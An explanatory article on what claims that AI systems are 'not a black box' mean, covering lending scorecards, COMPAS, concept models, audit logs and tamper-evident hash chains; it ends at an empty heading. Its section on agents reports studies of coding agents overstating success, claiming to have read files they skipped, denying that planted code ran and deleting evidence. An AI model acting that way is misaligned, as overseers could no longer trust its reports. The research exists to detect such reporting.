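# Claims that an AI system is "not a black box": what transparency requires and how it is tested

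## What people mean when they say an AI system is not a black box

In science and engineering, a black box is a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose inner workings are either secret or beyond anyone's understanding. The name goes back to radar research during the Second World War, when engineers at MIT's Radiation Laboratory housed amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled cases. Applied to artificial intelligence, the term is usually a complaint. For example, a bank's software turns down a loan, and nobody, perhaps not even the bank, can explain how it reached that decision. Companies that sell such systems, and some of the people who defend them, reply that their system is "not a black box". Some point to published documentation, others to an audit trail, a list of reasons, or some insight into how the system works internally. A system can meet one of these standards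 while failing the rest.

In an invented example, a lender's AI system declines an applicant who has a modest income, two missed payments on record and eight months at the current address. The letter gives the missed payments as the reason. That reason is sensible and may well be true, but the system might have declined the same person with a spotless payment record because of the eight months. Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), start from a similar decline and ask whether anyone can reconstruct how the lender's system reached it. They conclude that in the European Union, the organisation with the duty to explain often does not hold the evidence it would need.

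### Recorded and still opaque

In aviation, "black box" has a second, nearly opposite meaning. It is the flight recorder, which stores instrument readings and cockpit sound so that investigators can reconstruct a crash. An AI system can likewise keep excellent records of its operation and still be a black box in the engineering sense.

Suppose the lender keeps thorough logs, which record what went into the system, what it did and what came out, with times and versions. An investigator can then confirm from the applicant's file that the system received the right income, the two missed payments and the eight months, that a particular version of the model ran on a particular morning, and that its score fell below the cutoff. The investigator can't tell from the file which of the three facts led to the rejection.

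W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), stated the general limit in 1956. Someone studying a sealed box can learn only what can be worked out from the record of its inputs and outputs. Claude Shannon had shown for electrical networks that indefinitely many internal structures can produce the same outward behaviour. In the loan case, a system that rejects everyone with two missed payments and one that rejects everyone with less than a year at their address would leave identical entries for this applicant. Someone with a log of many thousands of applicants could tell those two rules apart, but might not be able to separate subtler ones, because the log holds only the cases that happened to come in. An investigator who can choose the inputs can learn more by running a counterfactual test, which changes one input and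 holds the rest fixed to see whether the decision changes. Here, that could mean running the application again with a clean payment record.

### Secrecy and complexity

In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) identifies three sources of opacity in systems that classify and rank people and things, such as those used for credit scoring and loan qualification: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy on the part of the person looking, and the nature of machine learning itself and the scale at which it works. A company can end secrecy by publishing, and a patient expert can help with illiteracy, but neither does much about opacity that comes from complexity.

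If the lender's system is a neural network, software first turns each fact on the application into a number. These numbers go to a layer of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the total, for instance replacing anything below zero with zero. For three inputs, a unit computes

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + b)$$

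where the *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s the weights, *b* a constant and *f* the fixed rule. The result, *a*, is an activation, and it becomes an input to the next layer, which does the same again. The last layer produces a single number, which the lender reads as the risk of default and compares with a cutoff.

A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights. It runs the network on past loans whose outcomes the lender knows and repeatedly adjusts each weight in whichever direction shrinks the error. Because the adjustments are made to improve predictions, no weight has to stand for something a loan officer would recognise. The rule *f* also means that the influence of one input can depend on the others. For example, eight months at an address might count heavily against an applicant with a modest income and hardly at all against one with a large income. So there may be no single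 weight, or small group of weights, that shows how much the time at the address mattered.

A language model does similar arithmetic on text. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a long list of numbers. Many layers then transform these lists and mix in information from earlier tokens, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. If the lender has a language model read the file and write the decision, the model generates both the word "declined" and the sentence giving the reason in this way. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the sentence describes the computation that led to "declined".

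Anyone who has the model can read all of these numbers, but discussions of transparency often mistake that access for understanding. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts modern networks with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what each number in the program meant and, with some confidence, what changing it would do. Nobody can do that for a large language model, even an open-weight one, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from the software security firm Semgrep, rates open-weight models as far harder to inspect than ordinary software, with no reliable tools for detecting tampering or hidden backdoors.

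### Understanding a model and getting reasons from it

Interpretability is how far a person can understand the process inside a model that produces its outputs. Explainability is how far a system, or a tool applied to it, can give a person reasons for a particular output. Many writers use the two words interchangeably or give them other meanings. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that researchers routinely claimed interpretability for their models without defining it. His reading of the literature suggested that the term was ill-defined, rather than that everyone agreed on a definition no one had written down. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes it as ill-defined. Consumer Reports' *Transparency, Explainability, and Interpretability in AI/ML Credit Underwriting Models* says that the lack of a common language is holding back efforts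 at transparency in lending.

Lipton proposed separating the question of how a model works from the question of what else people can learn from it. People can answer the first if the model is small enough for a person to work through, if each of its parts has a meaning, or at least if they understand the training procedure. Some simple models qualify. The second question covers explanations given after the fact, such as a sentence of justification, a picture highlighting part of the input, or a similar past case. These can be useful even when they reveal nothing about how the model works. Lipton concluded that anyone who claims interpretability should say which kind they mean and show evidence for that kind, which people who call a system "not a black box" rarely do.

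After-the-fact reasons may not be true. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gave the field the terms it uses to discuss this problem. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process that produced the output. The lender's letter is plausible whatever happened inside the system, since everyone knows that lenders dislike missed payments, but it is faithful only if the missed payments drove the decision. If the missed payments and the eight months both counted, a letter that mentions only the payments is true but incomplete.

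It is easy to build a system whose explanations are plausible but not faithful. One way is to train a second model to write explanations, using ones written by people as examples. It will learn to write what people would write, but Jacovi and Goldberg point out that nothing ties its text to the first model's reasoning. They consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning, which may be the worst outcome if the explanation is convincing but unfaithful.

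Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot test whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning, because people who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights parts of a text as the supposed grounds for a model's answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers explained by punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every explanation was false by design.

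They argue that perfect faithfulness is too much to ask, because any explanation short enough to be useful simplifies the process it describes, and a determined critic will always find an input where the explanation and the process differ. They would rather grade each explanation by how faithful it is, and for which tasks and inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and adds the condition that a check counts as evidence only if it could have refuted the explanation.

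### Official definitions

Lipton uses "transparency" to mean understanding the mechanism by which a model works, but official bodies use the word differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines it in *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*. There it means first disclosing that AI is being used, and then giving information about how developers build, train and operate the system. This information generally does not include source code or proprietary datasets. A lender could therefore meet much of the OECD's definition by publishing an accurate leaflet about a model that nobody on its staff understands.

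The OECD defines explainability as enabling the people affected by an AI system's outcome to understand how the system reached it, in plain enough terms that they can challenge it. This is closer to what the declined applicant wants. The OECD qualifies this with "to the extent practicable" and warns that explainability may reduce accuracy, since it can require developers to limit the variables to a number that people can follow. It accepts several forms of explanation, including the main factors in a decision or the reason a similar-looking case had a different outcome. The definition seems to imply that explanations must be faithful, since a false list of factors would hardly let anyone understand how the system reached a decision, but the OECD sets no test for faithfulness.

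According to comments that the lending company Upstart sent to the US standards agency NIST, one principle in the agency's draft framework on explainable AI was that systems should supply evidence or reasons for all their outputs, without the OECD's allowance for what is practicable.

### Four claims in one phrase

With these distinctions in hand, "not a black box" comes apart into four claims.

| The claim | What would make it true | What the declined applicant could learn |
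|---|---|---|
| "We disclose how it was built" | Outsiders can find out what the system is for, what data went into it, how its developers tested it and who oversees it | That a model trained on past loans assessed the application; nothing about this decision in particular |
| "We record what it did" | For any decision, an investigator can retrieve the inputs, the model version, the steps and the output, and can trust that nobody has altered them | Whether the lender had the facts right, for example eight months and not eighteen |
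| "It gives reasons" | In a weak sense, every decision comes with reasons; in a strong sense, tests show that those reasons are faithful | In the weak sense, what the lender says mattered; in the strong sense, what did |
| "We understand how it decides" | Someone can describe the process inside the model in terms a person can follow, and the description correctly predicts what happens when the inputs or internal parts change | How the three facts combined into a refusal, and when they would not have |

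In practice, people conflate these meanings. Zest AI (2024), which builds underwriting models, told members of the US House of Representatives that its models are "explainable, locked, and documented". "Explainable" is a claim about giving reasons, "documented" is a claim about disclosure, and "locked" means only that the model does not keep learning while in use. Upstart's *Fair lending* promises lenders a dashboard with the top reasons for approving or denying any selected application, which is enough for the weak sense of giving reasons. *AI in Lending*, an article by the software vendor LoanPro, goes further and recommends "audit trails that show exactly how each data point influenced the outcome". An ordinary audit trail cannot show this, because it records the data points and the outcome but not how the outcome would have changed if a data point had been different. A lender could use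 a tool to estimate influence and log the results, but the log would be no more accurate than those estimates.

The boldest version of the fourth claim came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In a 2023 letter to the US President, the firm acknowledged that advocates of AI safety rules often bring up the black-box nature of AI models, but said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It made the same statement in written evidence to a UK House of Lords committee's inquiry into large language models. The firm did not identify the advancements, but concluded that they ensured the integrity of open-source models.

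The statement was false. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that tries to work out what goes on inside neural networks, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter, later called the sentence "clearly incorrect" and said he had not proofread it. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, conceded under questioning that it was not true. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* reports these reactions. Its writers are committed critics of the AI industry, but the admissions by Carmack and Casado are hard to dismiss because they went against their own side's interest.

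The American Arbitration Association's claim is more modest and more typical. The association runs an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. The software summarises the submissions, analyses the key issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises where necessary and issues. *AI Arbitrator*, the association's page about the software, includes the question of whether parties can review the AI's draft before the final award. The answer begins, "Our AI arbitration platform is not a black box." Parties can check the software's summaries of their case for accuracy and comment on them for the human arbitrator, but they do not see its analyses of the key issues or the draft award. An earlier version from October 2025, *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, made the same claim and also described a process in which parties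 did not see the draft.

Checking the summaries is useful because a contract misread at that stage could spoil everything after it. But it shows the parties only the start of the process, not how the software weighs the arguments. Troutman's *The AI Arbitrator*, a law firm article, also says that the system is not a black box, because the association has published FAQs, ethics and privacy standards, and material on human oversight. This is disclosure, the first of the four claims, and the association could publish the same material about a system whose reasoning no one could follow.

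The association's better argument is that human decision-makers are opaque too. *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration's Future*, which it published in December 2025, reports that the association's president compared AI with judges and arbitrators, whose reasoning is not always visible. The paper also holds that designers can make AI auditable and explainable in ways that people cannot be. Lawyers at Debevoise make a similar argument in *AI Explainability Explained* (2025). They distinguish explaining the model from explaining the process and the data, and think that most decisions by generative AI can already meet the standard of explanation we expect of people.

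They may be right about that standard, but it is a low one. Lipton had already granted that people are interpretable only after the fact. We give reasons for our decisions, but the process that produces the reasons may be separate from the one that produced the decision. He also noted that in hiring and college admissions, decisions that officials attributed to "leadership" or "originality" have often disguised discrimination by race or gender. A loan officer can write "missed payments" on a form when the real reason was different, and an AI system that explains itself only as well as the loan officer leaves the applicant with the same doubt about the letter.

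## Models simple enough to read

Some models are small enough for a person to follow every step from the application to the decision. The claim "not a black box" can be literally true of these models, because a person can explain a decision by reading the model itself. The most familiar kind in lending is the scorecard, which adds or subtracts points for each fact about an applicant and compares the total with a cutoff.

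Suppose the lender in the earlier example replaces its neural network with a scorecard. Everyone starts with 600 points. The applicant's modest income adds 20, each of the two missed payments takes away 45, and the eight months at the current address take away 15:

$$600 + 20 - 45 - 45 - 15 = 515$$

The lender approves scores of 540 or more, so this application falls short by 25 points. Anyone with the scorecard can also work out which single changes would have reversed the decision.

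| Change, with everything else the same | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One missed payment instead of two | 560 | Approved |
| No missed payments | 605 | Approved |
| Long enough at the address to avoid the deduction | 530 | Declined |
| An income worth 45 points instead of 20 | 540 | Approved |

The letter blaming the missed payments is therefore faithful. The eight months lowered the applicant's score, but an applicant with no missed payments would have been approved despite them, and this applicant would have been rejected even without them. The scorecard lets people see the rule and dispute it, but it does not show why a missed payment takes off 45 points rather than 30, or whether it should.

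A scorecard is a simple case of an additive model, which has the form

$$\text{score} = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

where *b* is the starting value and each *f* turns one input into a contribution. In a scorecard, each *f* is a short table of points. In more flexible additive models it is a curve that software fits to past data, and a person can read the contribution off a graph. Each contribution depends on one input alone, so eight months at an address cost 15 points whatever the applicant earns. This makes the model readable, but it is also a restriction. If a short stay predicted default only among people with modest incomes, the model would miss the pattern unless its designers added a term for the two facts together.

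Short decision trees and rule lists work by asking questions in order. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints a list of three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. The list looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS found it by searching for the list that minimises

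$$\text{share of wrong predictions} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

The constant λ is the penalty for each rule. When λ is 0.01, a rule is worth including only if it reduces the share of wrong predictions by at least one percentage point.

Any of these models can become too large for a person to read. A decision tree with thousands of branches is one example. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work through models by hand and to predict how the output would change when an input changed. Participants' accuracy fell as the number of arithmetic and logical operations rose.

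### The case against explaining opaque models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should be made with readable models, and that adding explanations to an opaque model is a poor substitute. She mainly criticizes the practice of fitting a second, simpler model to imitate the opaque one. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a reader can't be sure which ones. Even an imitation that matches nearly every output may use different facts to reach them. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data on reoffending that Rudin has worked with, so an imitation could reproduce a model's scores by using race even if the original did not.

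Jacovi and Goldberg would grade such explanations by their faithfulness, but Rudin concludes that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that don't need them. She adds that a judge often knows things that are not in the database, such as how serious the crime was. The judge can see from a scorecard whether the score already counts that fact and how it compares with the other factors, but has to guess if the score is opaque.

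Rudin rejects the common belief that readable models predict less well, at least for data that come in columns with meaningful labels, such as income or number of missed payments. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved performance much more. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that readable and opaque models performed equally well on that data.

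She also suggests that this might happen often because a limited amount of data usually allows many different models that are about equally accurate, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a readable one. This is a conjecture, and much of the evidence comes from her own projects. It's still a serious challenge to a lender whose model uses a few dozen labelled columns, because the lender can test it by building the scorecard and comparing the two models.

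Rudin concedes that building a good readable model can take scarce expertise and a lot of computation. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies and research groups, suggests that a model with many inputs might better use a complex method, with an approximation to interpret it. Rudin objects to exactly this arrangement and answers that many of the inputs may be unnecessary. She proposes that regulators bar black boxes wherever an equally accurate readable model exists or, more modestly, make sellers report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The more modest proposal seems hard to argue with, since it would replace a general dispute about accuracy with a number for each case.

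### COMPAS, a simple model kept secret

Partnership on AI gives COMPAS, commercial software that scores defendants in the United States on their risk of reoffending, as an example of a model with many features. Rudin reports that her three-rule list predicts about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. Bao, Zhou and colleagues warn in *It's COMPASlicated* that researchers often use this kind of data as a benchmark without accounting for the complexities of criminal justice. Rudin's result is therefore weak support for using the three rules in court, but it does count against paying for COMPAS on grounds of accuracy.

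Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin thinks its documentation describes a model that people could read if the vendor, Northpointe (now equivant), published it. Its opacity is the kind that Burrell traced to deliberate secrecy. Outsiders therefore had to infer how it worked, and they disagreed. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a statistical model to the Broward County scores. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* reported that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for age, gender, criminal history and later reoffending.

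Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tested the vendor's description by plotting scores against age. The vendor's guide for practitioners gives the violence score as a weighted sum in which age has a fixed weight, so each extra year should lower the score by the same amount. At any given age, the lowest scores should belong to people with no earlier record and no other risk factors, whose scores reflect age alone. If the guide was right, these lowest scores would form a straight line, but they formed a curve. The violence score fell by about 0.2 points a year up to the age of 22 but by less than 0.03 a year after 48.

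This matters for the claim about race because ProPublica had sorted defendants into three broad age bands. Race and age are correlated in the data, so bands that broad can make an effect of age look like an effect of race. When Rudin and her co-authors subtracted the age curve from the COMPAS scores, adding race to their models barely improved predictions of the remainder. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. Their finding about age is much firmer than their finding about race. They had none of the questionnaire answers on work, education or drug use, and they acknowledged that only the designers of COMPAS could confirm their reconstruction.

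Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replying for the vendor, said that the critics had mistaken "a clearly informal description" for a complete technical one, and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope (quoted in Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*). The critics answered that the description was an equation, and took the reply as a sign that the age effect may be nonlinear, as they had inferred. Jackson and Mendoza had a better point about criminal history, since COMPAS counts arrests and the critics had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues reran the analysis with arrests, the link to criminal history, which they had earlier judged weak, became somewhat clearer.

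The critics also overstated how many answers the score uses. Rudin had argued that if a score needs more than 130 answers and clerks mistype 1% of them, over half of all questionnaires will contain an error. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different paper, equivant said that most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and don't affect the risk score. By 2020 Rudin and her co-authors accepted that the violence score uses at most 26. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 73% among 130 answers and 23% among 26, which is still high for a score that can affect someone's liberty.

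Jackson and Mendoza maintained that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and logic. Defendants don't have this access. The law review article *Privatizing Sentencing* describes *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case in which the developer refused an offender's request for information about the algorithm, calling it a trade secret. The state's supreme court found no violation of due process, partly because the sentencing judge had no more information than the defendant. By contrast, the Public Safety Assessment used in New Jersey has published weights, and the R Street Institute's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* notes that a person can calculate it by hand.

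### How people use a model they can read

A public formula does not show how judges or loan officers will use it. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary on the COMPAS study, objects that algorithms in criminal justice do little by themselves, and that a simple, published model is not enough to ensure that they do what we want.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested how being able to read a model affects the people using it. In four experiments, 3,800 participants recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw a model that used two facts, the floor area and the number of bathrooms, and others saw one that used eight. Half of each group could see the model's weights, and the rest saw only its predictions. With one exception, the researchers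 chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded price, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

In the first experiment, participants who could see the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions. This ability, called simulatability, is what a readable model should provide. Yet they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box, although most would have done better by accepting them. Showing all eight weights did not help either, and the participants who saw them were the worst at guessing the model's output.

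The researchers also tested whether participants would correct a bad prediction. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than those who could not. The result was the same in a second experiment, which scaled prices down to typical American levels. It disappeared in the third, where people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. In the fourth, a warning that the apartment had an unusual layout removed most of the difference, which suggests that seeing the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself.

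The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and trained loan officers might do better. The experiments also support readable models in one respect, since the researchers could design the trap only by seeing the weight on bathrooms. An auditor with time to study a model's weights can find where it will fail, even if a busy user looking at the same weights misses the failure.

### Readable parts inside a larger model

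A scorecard is readable only if each input already means something. A single pixel in a photograph means little, so nobody could understand a decision from a table of points for each pixel. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages with images and that interpretability is harder to define there. She suggests building readable steps into the network. One design she helped develop identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head, and adding up the similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

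In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network scores the input on concepts that people have named, and a second part, often a simple weighted sum, makes the decision from those scores alone. A lender could use a network to score bank statements for "irregular income" and "heavy borrowing", then feed both scores into a scorecard. The applicant could see how many points they lost for each concept.

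The weakness is leakage. A concept score can usually take many values, so training can pack extra information into it. If applicants from one district default more often, the network may learn to slightly raise the "irregular income" score for everyone who lives there. The scorecard would then show irregular income as the reason for a decision that the address had driven. Restricting each concept to yes or no leaves less room for leakage, but it also discards information that may help the predictions. A tester can check for leakage by changing only the address in the file and seeing whether the "irregular income" score changes.

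Guide Labs, an AI company, has built a concept layer into a language model. It released the model, which has 8 billion parameters, in February 2026. According to the announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), it can trace any token it generates to the input, to concepts a person can understand and to its training data. The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes how. Software labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, and a layer near the end of the network expresses its result in terms of them. The score for each possible token is then an exact sum:

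$$\text{token score} = \text{named concepts} + \text{unnamed concepts} + \text{remainder}$$

This has the same form as the scorecard, with two extra terms for whatever the named concepts do not cover. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), the company reports finding thousands of concepts in the unnamed part that it had not trained the model to learn, including one for British spelling.

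Guide Labs offers two main kinds of evidence, on the model's performance and on whether its concepts affect what it writes. It reports that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller models trained across a thousandfold range of computing power, adding concepts reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes changing what the model writes by finding and suppressing the concepts behind a harmful output, such as instructions for explosives.

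The suppression tests are the more relevant evidence, because they change the supposed cause and look for an effect. A forum post on the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts affecting its decisions. This objection largely fails for the final step, because every concept score with a nonzero weight changes the exact sum. Leakage is still possible, since a score labelled "chemistry" can affect the output while carrying information about something else. The sum also does not explain how the earlier layers produced the concept scores. Those layers are still a large neural network, and the concept module contains only 4% of the model's parameters.

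## What logs record and what they leave out

A lender can keep a record of everything its model received and produced, even if nobody can interpret the model. Suppose the lender in the running example uses a language model to read each application and draft a decision, which a loan officer then approves. A thorough log of the declined application would have entries like these.

| Entry | What it holds in this case | Question it answers |
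|---|---|---|
| Input | The application, with a modest income, two missed payments and eight months at the address | Did the system have the facts right? |
| Model version | The name and version of the model that replied | Which model wrote the draft? |
| Instructions | The lender's standing text on how to assess applicants | What did the lender ask for? |
| Retrieved documents | Two pages of lending policy, March edition | Which rules did the model have in front of it? |
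| Tool calls | A query to a credit bureau at 9:14, and the reply | Where did the payment record come from, and when? |
| Settings | Temperature, random seed, length limit | How did the software pick words from the model's probabilities? |
| Output | "Declined", and a sentence blaming the missed payments | What did the system decide, and what reason did it give? |
| Sign-off | The loan officer's name and "approved, 9:31" | Who took responsibility, and when? |

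These entries can settle many complaints. If the bureau confused the applicant with someone of the same name, its reply will show that. If the system used the March policy after the lender had replaced it in May, the log will show that too. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, 2026) proposes linking such technical entries to approvals and waivers, so that an organisation can also see who authorised each change to the system.

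None of the entries shows why the model weighed the facts as it did. A policy page might warn against applicants with short stays at an address, but the log can't show whether that page affected the answer. The output entry preserves the sentence about missed payments word for word, but that doesn't make the sentence a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. The same is true of a chain of thought, the working that a language model writes before its answer, if the log stores one. The sign-off might usefully show that the officer approved the draft ten seconds after it arrived, but it doesn't show what the officer thought of it.

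Lawyers at Debevoise say such a record offers "process explainability". Their example is the cover picture they made with ChatGPT for their own article. They could show the first prompt, every later version and the final edits, but they knew almost nothing about why the model used that font or those colours.

Many logs record less than the table lists. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes conventions for what software should log about its calls to AI models. Its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes the list of tools available to the model an opt-in field, so a log can follow the convention and omit the list. A log can also name the wrong company as the model's provider. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* says software should fill in that field to the best of its knowledge, because services from different companies accept requests in the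 same format. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, reached its final draft in the spring of 2026. The standard is meant partly to support the logging duties in the EU's AI Act.

### When several firms hold the evidence

The lender may not have all eight entries. It would have the application and the sign-off, but the firm that built its lending software might keep the instructions and the policy pages, and only the company that runs the model might know which version replied. Jankov and Piernot describe AI-assisted decisions as chains of this kind. They say that companies connecting their software to an AI service often log inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds or any later processing of the answer. Suppliers also update and replace the models they host.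 Without version records, it can be impossible to tell which configuration produced a contested decision.

The missing entries matter most when the firms blame each other. Suppose the model had recommended sending the application to a senior officer, and a rule in the lending software turned every such recommendation into a refusal. The model company's log would contain the recommendation, and the lender's the refusal. Only the software firm could show how one became the other, and only if it had logged the rule. A shared case number on all three logs would let an investigator match the entries and work out who was responsible.

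### Flight recorders for robots

A log can show why some machines acted as they did. Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, to help investigators discover how and why a robot caused an accident. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) develops the idea for robots with an "ethical governor", a component that checks the robot's planned actions against coded ethical rules. If the recorder stored the governor's internal states in the moments before an accident, an investigator could discover exactly why the robot made the wrong decision.

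This is plausible because the governor works in explicit steps, as a scorecard does. A recording of every activation in a neural network would give the investigator billions of unexplained numbers.

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the proposal into a draft standard. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so recording can't affect what the robot does. The suggested defaults are to store wheel movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and camera images every ten. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. In one sample record, sensors on one side of a robot give high readings, its two wheels are at different angles, and the decision field contains a code for turning left and the words "obstacle detected".

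The draft Ethical Black Box standard has only one field for the reason behind a robot's decision, and that field is optional. Almost all the other fields about the robot's operation are also optional, apart from the time and a checksum. The manufacturer decides what the decision codes mean, and the standard has no test of whether a logged reason such as "obstacle detected" made the robot turn. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) reports that the project team has built and tested working recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO.

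### What agents do and what they report

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, for example to open files, run programs or query a credit bureau. The surrounding software logs each tool call as it happens, and at the end the model writes a report of what it did, which is the record people usually read.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' logs with their reports in 5,851 sessions in which developers had used the agents for programming. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. This isn't a fault in itself, since a summary should be short, but it means the report can't replace the log. The researchers also tried to measure how many of the agents' claims were false, using a second language model as the checker. They abandoned this measure after the checker accepted 66 of 99 sampled claims,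 of which a person reading the same logs accepted only 36.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had people check 435 reports against the records. They found that 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. The researchers also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them, and overstated success was by far the most common fault. In one case, an agent reported that it had repaired a database's setup, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had written new code, but the code discarded every command it was supposed to run because each one began with a comment.

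In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models the same five tasks, each of which was to review a folder of files small enough for the model to read all at once. They counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in the tool log. By this lenient measure, agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 28% it didn't mention that it had skipped files. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

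These comparisons work only if the agent can't write or edit the log. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) reports 62 trials in which an agent ran planted code disguised as an ordinary software component. Agents showed awareness of a risk at some point in 46 of these trials, but only 13 of the final reports mentioned the security problem, and some of those 13 denied that the code had run. Some agents also deleted or overwrote the file that the code left behind, so inspecting the machine afterwards could also mislead. The researchers established what had happened from system logs independent of the agent.

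In the loan application, a log of tool calls would show if the agent claimed to have checked the address history but never sent the query. But if the agent reports that it declined the applicant because of the missed payments, the log cannot show whether that reason is false.

### Showing that nobody has edited the log

The lender's log is weak evidence if the lender could have edited it after the complaint arrived. A hash chain makes later edits detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same string. The lender's software builds the chain as follows.

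1. It computes the hash of the first entry and stores it.
2. It attaches that hash to the second entry and computes the hash of the two together.
3. It does the same for every later entry, so that each hash depends on all the entries before it.
4. At regular intervals, it sends the latest hash to someone outside the company.

For entry *n*, with *H* as the hash function and a bar for joining two texts, the rule is

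$$h_n = H(\text{entry}_n \mid h_{n-1})$$

An auditor repeats the calculation and compares the result with the hash the outsider holds. If someone has changed "eight months" to "eighteen months", that entry's hash and every later hash will be different. The fourth step is essential because a lender that controlled the whole chain could edit an entry and recompute the rest. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agents that use tools, places these outside hashes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. In the draft standard for robots, Winfield and colleagues specify only a non-cryptographic checksum for each record, which detects accidental damage but not edits by someone who also computes a new checksum.

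A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the credit bureau sent the wrong person's payment record, the chain preserves the mistake. The chain also can't reveal an event that the software never logged.

### Proving which model ran

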